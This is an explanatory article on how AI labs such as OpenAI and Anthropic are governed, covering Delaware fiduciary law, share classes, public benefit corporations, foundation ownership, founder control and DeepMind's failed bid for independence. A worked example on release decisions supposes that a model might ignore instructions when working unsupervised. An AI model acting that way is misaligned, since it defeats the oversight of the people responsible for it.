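# Governance of AI labs by their founders, funders and boards

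## Who controls an AI company and what a mission asks of it

The governance of an AI lab is the set of legal powers, contracts and promises that determine who makes the company's decisions and whose interests those people must serve. An AI lab here means a company that builds the most capable AI systems, such as OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, or Anthropic, which makes Claude. Both are businesses with investors, and both also have a mission, a purpose beyond profit written into their founding documents, which is roughly that advanced AI should benefit humanity.

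Whether a mission of this kind ever changes a decision depends on who holds power in the company. Investors have a strong claim to that power because the labs need so much of their money. Anthropic's initial public offering in November 2026 was the largest in history and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, as Combs (2026) reported in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*.

### From shareholders to the chief executive

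In an ordinary company, shareholders elect a board of directors, which appoints and can dismiss the chief executive, who runs the company from day to day. Shareholders own the company in the sense that its profit and sale value eventually go to them, but they cannot directly give orders. New students of company law often believe they can, a misconception corrected on Open Casebook, a site for free law textbooks.

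OpenAI's operating company and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so the most important rule is in Delaware law. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the business or directs the people who do, unless the statute or the company's certificate of incorporation provides otherwise. Founders who want an unusual distribution of power can write it into the certificate (often called the charter), which is the founding document a company files with the state. Some major transactions need the consent of shareholders as well as the board, according to the State of Delaware's *The Delaware Way*.

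A fiduciary duty limits how directors may use their power. Open Casebook's *Introduction to Fiduciary Duties* (2024) explains it as having to look out for the best interests of somebody else, which in an ordinary Delaware company means the corporation and its shareholders. The duty of loyalty forbids directors to put their own interests first, and the duty of care requires them to make informed decisions. Directors who study the papers, act in good faith and still make a disastrous decision have not broken the duty of care, and courts will generally leave that decision alone (lawyers call this the business judgment rule). Fiduciary duty therefore protects fairly well against directors who steal or neglect their work, but poorly against those who use bad judgment.

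An ordinary share carries economic rights and control rights. Economic rights are a claim to part of the company's profit or sale value. Control rights are the power to elect and remove directors and to vote on major decisions. In the simplest company, a tenth of the shares brings a tenth of the profit and a tenth of the votes, but founders can choose a different arrangement.

OpenAI is the clearest case of an AI company in which control is separate from economic ownership. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, when the company reorganised in October 2025, the OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, held 26% of the operating company. Microsoft held slightly more, about 27%, and employees, former employees and other investors held the remaining 47%. But the Foundation appoints every director and can replace any of them at any time.

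Anthropic has cut the rights into smaller pieces. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document that a US company files before it first sells shares to the public, describes several classes of share:

- Class A shares carry economic rights and one vote each. The public buys these.
- Class N shares carry the same economic rights and, with narrow exceptions, no vote. The holders are mainly business partners.
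- Class T shares carry no economic rights, but generally confer the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. They belong to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees with no financial stake in the company.
- A single Class F share, also without economic rights, carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of the remaining directors. It belongs to a company whose members are Anthropic's seven co-founders.

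Someone who buys Class A shares gets a full claim on the profit but cannot outvote the founders, even with the support of every other outside shareholder. A further class gives employees a vote on a few limited matters.

Large investors seem willing to accept shares without a vote. Alongside its public sale, Anthropic sold about $26.0 billion of nonvoting Class N shares to Google, Microsoft, NVIDIA and four other technology companies (Anthropic, 2026). They paid $83 a share, the same price the public paid for voting shares. Even investors who value votes could have reason to pay that price. A Class N share generally converts into a Class A share when its holder sells it to an unrelated buyer, so the missing vote need not lower the resale price, and these investors' votes could not have decided the outcome anyway.

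The word "trustee" needs a little explanation, since most trusts exist to look after property for particular people, such as someone's children. Anthropic's is a purpose trust, which trustees run to achieve a stated aim. Besides electing directors, its trustees have a right to advance notice of certain important board actions, as Anthropic's lawyers explained in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023). With that, the main actors and their levers look like this:

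| Actor | Who they are | Main levers |
|---|---|---|
| Founders | The people who start the company and often go on to run it | They write the first charter, and can keep a majority of the votes for themselves |
| Funders | Donors, and investors who buy shares | They can refuse money or attach terms to it; they vote if their shares allow it |
| Directors | The members of the board | They appoint and dismiss the chief executive, and can approve or stop major decisions |
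| Trustees | People who hold powers for a stated purpose, with no claim on the profit | At Anthropic, they elect and remove most of the directors and hear of key actions in advance |

One person can hold several of these roles. Dario Amodei is a founder of Anthropic, its chief executive and one of its directors. Sam Altman is OpenAI's chief executive and sits on the board that has the power to dismiss him.

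### What the missions leave open

OpenAI's mission is to "ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity". (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, usually means AI that can match people across most kinds of work.) Anthropic's certificate gives its purpose as "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term benefit of humanity. The two differ slightly. OpenAI's mission is a result that another company could in principle bring about, while Anthropic's purpose is an activity and presupposes that Anthropic should be building advanced AI. Anthropic sometimes describes its mission less formally, as when it announced a new trustee and wrote of "ensuring a safe transition through transformative AI", but its directors have a legal duty to weigh the wording in the certificate.

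How much guidance does either sentence give a director? Suppose a new model is ready and will sell well, but some of the staff want two more months to test whether it could help somebody build a weapon, or whether it ignores instructions when working unsupervised. The board can release it now or wait.

Suppose that releasing a model now, instead of after two months of testing, would bring in an extra $2 billion of profit. Suppose also that the model, as it stands, has a one in a thousand chance of leading to a disaster that costs the world $10 trillion, and that the testing would find and fix the fault. If the company is worth $1.5 trillion, as Anthropic was at its listing, the disaster would wipe out the shareholders, but they cannot lose more than their shares are worth. On average, the risk therefore costs them a thousandth of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion. That is less than the $2 billion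 profit, so directors who care only about profit will release the model. The same risk costs the world a thousandth of $10 trillion, or $10 billion, so directors who count everybody's losses have a good reason to wait.

So far the mission seems to favor delay instead, but "humanity" also includes everyone who would have used the model during those two months. If early access is worth $15 billion to them beyond what they pay, releasing is again the better choice. If a less careful rival is about to release something similar, waiting may prevent very little harm. If the odds of the event are one in ten thousand, the expected harm drops to $1 billion and the delay looks wasteful, but nobody knows how to measure odds that small for an event that has never happened. Some of the harm would be deaths, possibly of people not yet born. Two directors could agree on every fact and still disagree about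 how to weigh those deaths against a cure that arrives two months sooner.

Directors who care only about profit also have to guess at the odds, but they know what they are measuring and can check many of their guesses against the accounts within a few quarters. Directors with a mission to prevent disasters cannot check their guesses about those disasters this way, because accounts do not record a disaster that did not happen.

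Excluding shareholders' interests from a decision helps less than one might hope. OpenAI's directors must consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities on the public's behalf, obtained this concession before they let the company restructure. Not For Private Gain's *Sept. 2026 Update* (2026), from a group that campaigns on OpenAI's restructuring, treats it as the most important of 20 concessions. The Foundation can also halt the release of a model, as Not For Private Gain's *November Update* noted. In the example, these terms exclude the shareholders' $2 billion and make it clear who may order a delay, but the directors must still weigh the users' $15 billion, the rival and the unknown odds.

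A court is also unlikely to settle what the mission requires, because the business judgment rule gives directors broad discretion. Within wide limits, the people with the power to decide therefore determine what the mission means. This is why arguments about the governance of AI labs are so often about who picks the directors.

### Setting a direction, holding it and answering for it

On this account, the people who govern an AI lab have to set a direction, hold to it under commercial pressure, and answer to people outside the company.

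Setting a direction means turning "benefit humanity" into something that staff can apply on an ordinary working day, for instance by deciding in advance which test results would stop a release. If nobody does this, a measure that is easier to apply will tend to take its place. Revenue is an obvious candidate. In early December 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told staff that the company's "north star" would be "time-discounted revenue", a measure in which money counts for more the sooner it arrives. Staff should weigh a project's effect on revenue before starting it, and plan around six months rather than two years, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI makes revenue its 'north star' ahead of its planned IPO*, who was relaying a Bloomberg report. (An IPO, or initial public offering, is a company's first sale of shares to the public; OpenAI plans one for 2027.)

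Brockman also said that long-term bets such as drug development would continue, and he told staff to resist pressures "which get in the way of the mission" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Tells Staff Revenue Is Its New 'North Star' as IPO Nears*). That instruction is harder to follow than the one to pursue revenue, because an employee can estimate a project's revenue with a spreadsheet, while working out which pressures get in the way of the mission requires judgment that the board itself might struggle with.

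Anthropic's filings indicate how strong the commercial pressure is. The company took in $17 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026, about twelve times as much as a year earlier, but still made an operating loss of $567 million, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*. It had also committed to spending $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure, with $70 billion due within twelve months, according to the Associated Press' *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Four quarters like the third would bring in $68 billion, so those payments would use up all of the company's revenue and leave nothing for salaries or other costs.

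Anthropic may well manage this. Its revenue grew by 47% in that quarter, and the two share sales in November raised roughly another $118 billion before fees. But a company with such bills to pay needs to keep growing, and its directors will feel the cost of a two-month delay more sharply than they would without those bills.

The usual worry under this sort of pressure is mission drift, in which commercial aims gradually replace a company's stated purpose. Drift rarely requires a decision to abandon the mission. Each delay that the board shortens can look reasonable on its own, which also makes drift hard to prove from outside. Brockman's memo, for example, is consistent with drift but also with a company that wants to pay for its mission. Better evidence would come from cases where revenue and the mission clearly conflicted and outsiders could see which one the company chose.

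Some founders have tried to guard against drift by installing mission guardians: people or bodies that investors do not choose, with the power to put the mission above investors' wishes. The OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's trust are the two leading examples. The legal scholars Fried and Reiter, in *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, argue that such guardians build a conflict into the company, since it raises billions from people who want profit and then lets others decide how much of that profit to give up. (The ice-cream maker in the title is the only earlier company where they found guardians of this kind.)

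The standard criticism is that guardians will do too little, because they gain nothing personally by pursuing the mission and face constant pressure from founders, investors and employees paid partly in shares. Fried and Reiter accept this but add that guardians may also do too much. A guardian who doesn't answer to investors or share in their losses can take a drastic step that hurts both the company and the mission. If Fried and Reiter are right, making guardians more independent reduces the first danger but increases the second, and a designer has to choose how much of each to accept.

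People outside the company have no shares and no vote, but they would bear much of the harm if something went wrong. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic told prospective shareholders its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the losses from a catastrophic incident. This is the gap in the worked example above, where only the shareholders' losses were capped at $1.5 trillion.

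Yet Anthropic wrote these warnings for prospective investors. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to everybody else, and argues that AI companies need a second prospectus to cover them. Outsiders would then at least know what risks they face, though disclosure would give them no way to act on that knowledge.

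Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. In *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the company explains that this legal form allows its board to consider the wider effects of decisions such as deploying an AI system, but does not make directors directly accountable to the public. Anthropic says it created the trust partly for this reason. However, the trustees are not directly accountable to the public either, and nobody outside the company votes for them.

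## Choosing a legal form

Before founders can decide who sits on the board, they have to choose the kind of legal entity that the board will run. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, while Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation (PBC) since its first certificate in 2021. The other two candidates are the ordinary corporation, which is what most startups choose, and the company owned by a foundation, which is fairly common in northern Europe. For a founder with a mission, these are the main differences:

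| Form | Who can enforce the purpose | Who can change it | How it raises money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonprofit | The attorney general | The directors, within limits that courts and the attorney general police | Gifts, grants, loans and sales; it has no shares to sell |
| Ordinary corporation | Nobody, unless the purpose is profit | The board and a majority of the shareholders' votes | Shares and loans |
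| Foundation-owned company | The foundation's board, under a public supervisor | The foundation's board, usually with official consent | Its own profits, loans, and shares if the foundation keeps enough votes |
| PBC | Shareholders with a large enough holding | The board and a majority of the shareholders' votes, unless the charter sets a higher bar | Shares and loans |

### The nonprofit

A nonprofit corporation has no shareholders. It can sell products and pay its staff well, but it cannot distribute a surplus to the people who fund or run it. If it is also a charity, as OpenAI's nonprofit is, its property must serve its stated purposes. The directors may sell that property, but they must get a fair price, and the money still belongs to the charity. They can amend the purposes, but gifts made for the old purposes generally stay tied to those purposes unless a court agrees to a change. If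 the charity closes, its remaining assets go to other charitable work.

Donors and the public usually cannot sue a charity that strays from its purpose. Attorneys general can, but Fried and Reiter suspect that they may lack the will, means or political clout to do so, and cite another scholar who complains that their offices are too busy and understaffed to police charities properly. Attorneys general have much more leverage when a charity needs their approval. In 2025, for example, OpenAI dropped a plan to end its nonprofit's control of the business after talks with the attorneys general of California and Delaware.

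Under § 363 of the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations*, a nonprofit without stock cannot merge with a public benefit corporation (PBC), so founders who regret starting a charity cannot simply merge it into a PBC with investors. A charity may still own shares in a PBC, as the OpenAI Foundation does.

The drawback of the nonprofit form is that it makes raising money harder. Anthropic itself sold about 1.10 billion shares at $83 each in its initial public offering, raising roughly $91.6 billion before fees, based on figures in Anthropic (2026) and the company's later closing announcement. A nonprofit has nothing comparable to offer, since donors get no return and lenders want regular repayments that a young lab may be unable to make. OpenAI dealt with this in 2019 by putting a for-profit company under the nonprofit, at first with a cap on investors' returns.

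A founder should treat the choice of a charity as close to permanent. Fried and Reiter think OpenAI still has guardians whom its investors cannot remove because it began as a nonprofit and could not easily discard the arrangement later. Someone worried about mission drift may regard this near-permanence as the best feature of the form.

### The ordinary corporation

An ordinary corporation can announce any mission it likes. Google put its motto "Don't Be Evil" in the prospectus for its 2004 share sale, but the words were not legally binding (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*). In July 2026 Delaware's Court of Chancery, which hears the state's company cases, held that the directors of an ordinary corporation must act "with the sole focus of stockholder wealth maximization" (quoted in Gadinis, 2026, *Berkeley Law professor*).

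This matters less in routine decisions than it may seem. Directors can nearly always argue that caution protects the brand or avoids lawsuits, and the business judgment rule makes courts reluctant to disagree. In the earlier example of the two-month delay, the directors of an ordinary company could probably order the extra tests without much legal risk. But Fried and Reiter think this freedom covers only modest, subtle or occasional sacrifices of profit. A lab that intends to give up large sums openly and repeatedly would have a weaker legal position.

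It would be weaker still if the company were up for sale. Under the *Revlon* doctrine, named after a 1980s fight over the cosmetics company, directors who sell control must seek the best price for the shareholders. Gadinis illustrated the problem to Ortutay with Elon Musk's purchase of Twitter in 2022. Musk's offer was so far above what the Twitter directors' advisers thought the company was worth that, in Gadinis's view, the directors would have breached their duties by refusing it, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police a public forum.

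Delaware boards have some freedom to reject a bid when they have not decided to sell. But if a rival with weaker safety rules made a very generous offer for a lab, directors of an ordinary corporation would find it hard to refuse on the ground that the buyer is careless.

### The company owned by a foundation

Some founders give their company to a foundation instead of selling it or leaving it to their children. The foundation is a nonprofit without owners that holds enough votes to control the for-profit company. Its board usually picks its own successors. The Carlsberg Foundation's *Long-Term Ownership and Value Creation in Enterprise Foundations* lists the brewer Carlsberg, the German engineering company Bosch, Sweden's Wallenberg companies and India's Tata Group as examples.

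The founder writes the purpose into the foundation's charter, and a public authority supervises the foundation. Denmark has a special statute for such foundations. In the United States, the supervisor is again the attorney general if the foundation is charitable, and attorneys general may have concerns other than the founder's purpose. In 2002 Pennsylvania's attorney general, largely out of concern for the local community, went to court to stop the trustees of the Hershey Trust from selling the chocolate maker it controls, and the trustees abandoned the plan. American founders also face a tax obstacle, because a private foundation that holds more than about a fifth of a company's voting stock generally has to pay a penalty tax.

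A company controlled by a foundation can still have other investors. The Hershey Trust has roughly 80% of the votes in The Hershey Company, according to Fried and Reiter, but anyone can buy the company's shares. Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug maker, likewise has public investors in Denmark and the United States.

*Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance* (Thomsen, 1996) compared the 300 largest Danish companies using their accounts from 1982 to 1992, and found that those owned by foundations did slightly better than those owned by individuals or by scattered shareholders. The result surprised Thomsen. Economists had reason to expect foundation-owned companies to do badly, because nobody with their own money at stake keeps watch over the people in charge.

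A larger body of Danish research followed. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen et al., 2018) found that foundations kept their companies longer than other kinds of owner did, and that foundation-owned companies survived longer. The working version of the study also reported that foundation-owned companies carried less debt, replaced their managers less often and scored higher on an index of long-term behavior in finance, investment and employment.

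Some broader evidence comes from a study of 28 countries, which one of its researchers describes in IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success*. The study found that foundation-owned companies scored 7.7 to 8.3 percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings, and remained financially competitive. Such ratings depend a good deal on a company's policies and disclosures, so higher scores are weak evidence that a company would give up profit for a principle.

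None of this proves that foundation ownership makes a company last. Founders may be more likely to endow a foundation with a company that is already large and profitable, and low debt might help a company survive under any owner. *Performance Drivers in Foundation-owned Firms* (Kuhn and Thomsen, 2018) discloses that nine industrial foundations, including those of Novo Nordisk and Carlsberg, helped pay for the Danish research project, although researchers on the project have stated that nobody interfered with their work. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of studies from Scandinavia, the Netherlands, Germany, Italy and the United States, is favorable overall but warns that success depends on a climate of good governance "that cannot be taken for granted".

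For an AI company, the larger doubt is that these foundations need profit to fulfil their purposes. Fried and Reiter concluded that neither Hershey nor Novo Nordisk should reassure OpenAI's investors. The Hershey Trust supports a school, and its trustees would breach their duty if they appointed directors who put other aims ahead of profit. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's objectives are to give the business a stable basis and to fund medical research, diabetes care in hospitals and various scientific and humanitarian causes. Those causes require money from the business, so selling more medicine helps the foundation achieve its own aims.

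Bosch avoids the conflict by having almost no outside owners. A charitable foundation holds about 94% of the shares in the profit but no votes. A separate industrial trust holds 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants hold the rest.

A closer comparison for an AI lab would be a chocolate maker controlled by a charity for the prevention of tooth decay. The charity would repeatedly have to decide how much chocolate was too much, and its decisions would cost the other shareholders money. Hardly any such companies exist, so a founder cannot learn from the Danish studies how one would perform.

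Some of the evidence does seem to apply to AI labs. A board that picks its own members can keep control of a company for a very long time without ruining it, so mission guardians are not bound to be incompetent. But survival was associated with low debt and patience, and a lab that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to computing has neither.

A foundation with a stronger interest in profit more closely resembles the successful cases, but it is also less likely to give profit up. The OpenAI Foundation owns part of the business it controls, so sacrificing profit also leaves its directors less money for causes they favor. Fried and Reiter expect this to make the directors a little less willing to choose the mission over profit.

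### The public benefit corporation, step by step

Delaware has allowed public benefit corporations since 2013, under a statute that is eight short sections long. The law firm Weil counts nearly two dozen that are publicly traded or soon will be. Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company both use the form.

To become a PBC, a company must state at the top of its certificate that it is a PBC and name at least one specific public benefit. The statute defines a public benefit loosely, as any positive effect, or reduction of a negative effect, on some category of people, communities or interests, as long as it isn't just an effect on shareholders as shareholders. Supporting a local opera, for example, would qualify. The statute doesn't require any official to check whether the benefit is worthwhile or whether the company pursues it.

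Section 365(a) requires directors to balance profit, the stated benefit and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, but it gives no weights. Fried and Reiter point out that directors could weight the three equally or give profit only 20%. Under the text alone, a different board could give profit 80%.

Under Section 365(b), directors who make such a decision have met their duties if they were informed and disinterested, unless "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve" the decision. For example, a board might have to choose between releasing a model now and testing it for two more months. If the directors have read the test results and have no conflict of interest, the section protects them whichever they choose, because sensible people would approve of either decision.

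Under § 365(c), owning shares in the company does not by itself create a conflict of interest. A director with a large holding of the lab's stock can therefore vote to release a model and usually still count as disinterested. This rule is fairly generous for companies whose shares may jump in value because of one product.

Directors who fail even this test will rarely have to pay damages. A Delaware charter can excuse directors from paying damages for carelessness, though not for disloyalty or bad faith. Under Section 365(c), a failure to balance doesn't count as disloyalty or bad faith unless the director had a conflict of interest or the charter provides otherwise. Fried and Reiter note that OpenAI's charter includes this protection. Shareholders could still ask a court to block a decision, but they have less reason to sue if the directors won't owe damages.

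Under § 366, the company must send its shareholders a statement at least once every two years about how it has promoted its public benefit and the interests of the people it affects. The statement must include the board's objectives, the standards the board chose for measuring progress, facts based on those standards, and an assessment of the company's success. The board therefore judges the company by standards it chose itself. Experts complained to Ortutay that Anthropic similarly has wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. A company may bind itself to publish the statement, report more often or have an outsider certify its work, but the statute doesn't require any of these.

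### Who may sue

Under § 367, only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and they must together own at least 2% of the company's shares on the day they file. If the company is listed, the threshold is 2% or shares with a market value of $2 million, whichever is less.

Two percent of Anthropic's $1.5 trillion value at its listing is $30 billion, so the $2 million test is the one that counts. At $83 a share:

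$2,000,000 ÷ $83 ≈ 24,096.4

A shareholder would therefore need 24,097 shares. Shareholders can also pool their holdings, so 241 people who each held 100 shares, worth $8,300, would be enough.

The stock market listing greatly reduced the amount of stock needed to bring a lawsuit. In May 2026 Anthropic was still private, and investors valued it at $965 billion in a funding round that Anthropic announced. At that valuation, a lawsuit would have required stockholders with about $19.3 billion of stock. Only the founders and the largest investors could have come close, and they could usually have contacted the company directly instead. After the listing, a moderately rich person who worries about AI can afford enough stock to qualify.

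Many suits against directors are derivative suits, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf. Delaware generally requires the plaintiff in such a suit to have owned shares when the directors made the disputed decision, and § 367 does not change that rule. An activist who buys $2 million of stock after a reckless release has probably bought too late to bring a derivative suit over it.

Even a $2 million minimum is stricter than the rule for ordinary corporations. Open Casebook notes that Delaware requires no minimum holding for derivative suits in those companies, so a single share can be enough. The PBC statute lets shareholders enforce a new duty, but makes it harder for small shareholders to sue.

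Members of the public who own no shares cannot sue a public benefit corporation for neglecting its mission. Under Section 365(b), directors owe them no duty on account of their interest in the public benefit, or because the company's conduct affects them. Someone injured by an AI system may be able to sue over the injury under other laws. Anthropic's stated benefit is to humanity, so nearly all of its intended beneficiaries are unable to enforce it.

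### Dropping the status

Delaware's PBC statute no longer requires a special vote for a company to stop being a PBC. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017) had a section on the votes needed for certain amendments and mergers, and dropping the status then required the approval of two-thirds of the voting stock. Delaware removed that requirement in 2020, so the general rule for amending a certificate now applies, under which the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting stock approve it. Elon Musk's xAI, formerly a Nevada company, has already given up the equivalent status in that state.

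If Anthropic's certificate required only a majority vote to change the company's stated benefit, the co-founders could give shareholder approval on their own, since their Class F share carries a majority of the votes on general matters. But the board would have to propose the change first, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. At OpenAI, the Foundation can veto any change to the stated benefit. Both companies wrote these protections into their own terms, and a founder who files only the standard PBC paperwork won't have them.

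A company can also remain a public benefit corporation while changing the benefit it promises. Willison (2026) found from copies of Anthropic's certificates that in the first, from 2021, the company promised to develop advanced AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity". Later versions are worded differently, and the current one refers to humanity's long-term benefit. The change looks harmless, and might even be an improvement for people who worry mostly about catastrophes.

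### What the form permits and what it compels

Judges had said very little about this until July 2026, when the Court of Chancery decided *Drakes Landing v. Tilden Park*. The case concerned MPower Financing, a PBC that lends to international students. According to the law firm Reed Smith, MPower was short of cash in early 2025. Two of its lenders offered $20 million in a deal that would also convert their existing loans into shares. This would raise their stake from around 25% to nearly 85%, according to the summary in *Delaware Chancery* (2026). A committee of independent directors examined the offer for the company, and other shareholders sued to stop the deal.

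The plaintiffs lost before trial. Morrison Foerster's *Delaware Court of Chancery Examines Fiduciary Duties of PBC Directors* (2026) explains that they had not alleged enough to overcome the protection in § 365(b), and that the court dismissed the case and barred them from filing it again. The judge also held that the *Revlon* duty to get the highest price does not apply to a PBC's directors. Wachtell Lipton (2026), another law firm, writes that these directors "can and must" balance the shareholders' interests against the others. The judge left open whether courts should review such sales more closely than ordinary decisions.

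This helps founders who want legal cover. In Gadinis's Twitter example, directors of a PBC could refuse the rich bidder they distrusted, or sell to a better owner for less. They can also be open about smaller sacrifices of profit. Gadinis quotes a letter in which Anthropic's founders told prospective investors that the company had held back its most capable model until it had satisfactory safeguards, "forgoing substantial revenue and ceding ground to competitors". Directors of an ordinary corporation could have made the same decision, but they would have been wise to describe it as good for profits.

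The PBC form also doesn't seem to deter investors. Anthropic priced its shares above the range it had first proposed (Oreskovic, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, 2026) and still sold all of them. A nonprofit could not have raised that money, and an ordinary corporation could have raised it but would have had a weaker legal basis for spending any of it on the mission. Together, these are strong arguments for choosing a PBC over either.

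Less encouragingly, the price may have been high because investors thought the balancing duty would cost them very little. They would presumably have paid less if they had expected the directors to give up a large part of the profit. Some may instead have trusted that safety is good for business, which is roughly how Gadinis describes Anthropic's appeal to banks, insurers and drug makers.

They would have some reason to think so. The MPower ruling protected a deal that, according to Law360's *Del. Chancery Axes Student Loan Co. 'Unfair' Lender Deal Suit*, hands control of a mission-driven company to two hedge funds. That may well have been the right decision, since a lender that runs out of cash cannot help any students. But § 365(b) protects directors' discretion whichever way they use it. The plaintiffs were investors who objected to the dilution of their own shares, but a shareholder who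 complained that a board had neglected the public benefit would face the same protection.

In a plain PBC, moreover, only shareholders can elect the board or sue it over the balancing duty. Directors who give up too much profit may lose their seats at the next election, while those who give up too little face only an unlikely lawsuit from other shareholders. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test comes when the public benefit becomes costly. The PBC form lets directors choose the benefit in that situation, but almost all of the pressure on them is to choose profit.

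Founders can make the form stricter through their certificate. It can treat a failure to balance as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages. Founders who plan to sit on the board may hesitate to include this term, since they would be exposed themselves. The certificate can also require an annual public report and an outside certifier, and it can fix the balance in advance for certain decisions, as OpenAI's does for safety and security.

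## Leaving control with a founder or a parent company

Most AI companies have no mission guardian. Either a founder holds most of the votes or a larger company owns the lab outright, so the founder or the parent's management decides what the mission requires.

Founders usually keep control through dual-class shares, a structure in which some shares carry far more votes than others. At Meta, which owns Facebook and builds its own AI models, Mark Zuckerberg's shares carry ten votes each and the public's carry one. In 2025 he owned about 13.6% of the company. For every 100 shares, he therefore had 136 votes and everyone else had 86.4:

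136 ÷ (136 + 86.4) ≈ 61%

He could sell 30% of his shares and still have a majority. Structures like this used to be unusual. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 41% of the companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock, compared with about 10% over the previous four and a half decades.

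### The case for trusting a founder

The best reason to leave a founder in control is that nobody can fire them for giving up money. In the earlier example, testing a model for two more months costs the company $2 billion. A hired chief executive who orders the delay may lose the job if shareholders are angry enough, but shareholders can't remove a founder who holds 61% of the votes.

Zuckerberg has tolerated large losses at Meta. In 2022 the company's shares lost almost two-thirds of their value, partly because investors disliked his spending on virtual reality, and the virtual reality division lost $13.7 billion that year. He cut costs elsewhere and laid off thousands of people, but the division lost another $16.1 billion in 2023. He was defending a product he believed in, so we don't know whether he would accept similar losses for the sake of safety.

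A founder can also act quickly. Fried says in *Anthropic is about to sell a safety mission Wall Street can veto* (Gioino, 2026) that having to win over a trust or its directors can "throw sand in the gears" of a fast-moving business. If a model turns out to be dangerous, a founder can withdraw it that afternoon without first explaining the problem to anyone, but can also rush out a release just as quickly.

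Founder control also makes it clear who is responsible. When a board of nine makes a bad decision, each director can blame the other eight, but at Meta everyone knows the responsibility is Mark Zuckerberg's. It is less clear what consequences he would face. Delaware courts closely examine deals between a company and its controlling shareholder, such as one setting that shareholder's pay. But a founder who shortens a safety test isn't making a deal with the company, so the business judgment rule protects the decision as usual, and the founder mainly risks a bad reputation.

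Ilya Sutskever sat on the OpenAI board that dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, and Mira Murati briefly replaced Altman as chief executive. Both have since founded their own labs, and Fried and Reiter note that neither adopted mission guardians. Their experience at OpenAI may have convinced Sutskever and Murati that guardians don't work, though founders also have an obvious reason to prefer staying in charge.

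Investors in founder-controlled technology companies have done well. Among tech companies that have gone public since 1980, Ritter found that those with dual-class shares outperformed similar stocks by roughly 19 percentage points in the three years after listing, while those with a single class underperformed them by 2.4 points. The founders' extra votes may not have caused this, since founders of the most promising companies are probably the ones who can insist on them.

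### What secure votes leave unsolved

Secure voting control does not change what a founder stands to gain from a release. Suppose the founder owns a tenth of the $1.5 trillion lab in the earlier example. Releasing the model now earns the founder $200 million of the extra profit, while the one in a thousand chance of ruin costs the founder $150 million on average. A founder who cares only about money will release the model, as the other shareholders would. Whether the company waits depends on the founder's conscience, and nobody can replace the founder if that changes.

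Founders sometimes change their minds. In July 2024 Zuckerberg published an argument for open-source AI, meaning models that anyone can download and modify, and claimed that openness would make AI safer. A year later, in an essay about superintelligence, he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it chose to open-source. Experts disagree about which policy is safer. Zuckerberg needed nobody's consent to make the change, and people who had joined Meta or built products because of the earlier policy had no vote.

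Founders also retire and die. Meta warns investors in its annual reports that if Zuckerberg dies, his shares will go to people or entities he has designated. Heirs who have never worked at an AI developer could then control one of the world's largest. Founders can plan for this by endowing a foundation, as Carlsberg's did, or by specifying in the charter when their control expires. The special share of Anthropic's seven co-founders, for example, lapses if, for 90 days, fewer than three of them remain members of the company that holds it.

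### DeepMind's attempts at independence

The founders of a lab owned by a larger company don't have the votes to control it. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 and sold it to Google in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. They tried to protect DeepMind's mission by getting promises from Google. *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board* (Efrati, 2014) reported that Google agreed to set up an ethics board. Google also reportedly promised the founders that it would not use their technology for military purposes.

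Three years later, DeepMind was still refusing to disclose who sat on the ethics board, what its members discussed or whether they had ever officially met, according to a Guardian article on the Oxford Martin School's website. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether the board was active, but senior DeepMind staff cited it as a way the company was trying to lead on ethics.

DeepMind's founders spent years negotiating with Google for a more independent legal structure, and at a staff retreat in 2017 they described a plan to separate from the company. They considered a structure that nonprofits use. They argued that no single company should control AI as powerful as the kind they were trying to build. Google replied that this made no sense after all the money it had put in. In 2019 alone, DeepMind lost £477 million and its parent waived £1.1 billion of its debts. In April 2021, DeepMind's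 leaders told their staff that Google had called off the talks. Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* relays the Wall Street Journal report that made this public a month later.

Google's position was defensible. It had paid for years of research that earned little, including early work on AlphaFold, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins and for which Hassabis later shared a Nobel Prize. An independent DeepMind might have run out of money before that work succeeded. But the founders also had much less bargaining power than in 2014, when Facebook wanted to buy DeepMind too, because after the sale they could threaten to do little except leave.

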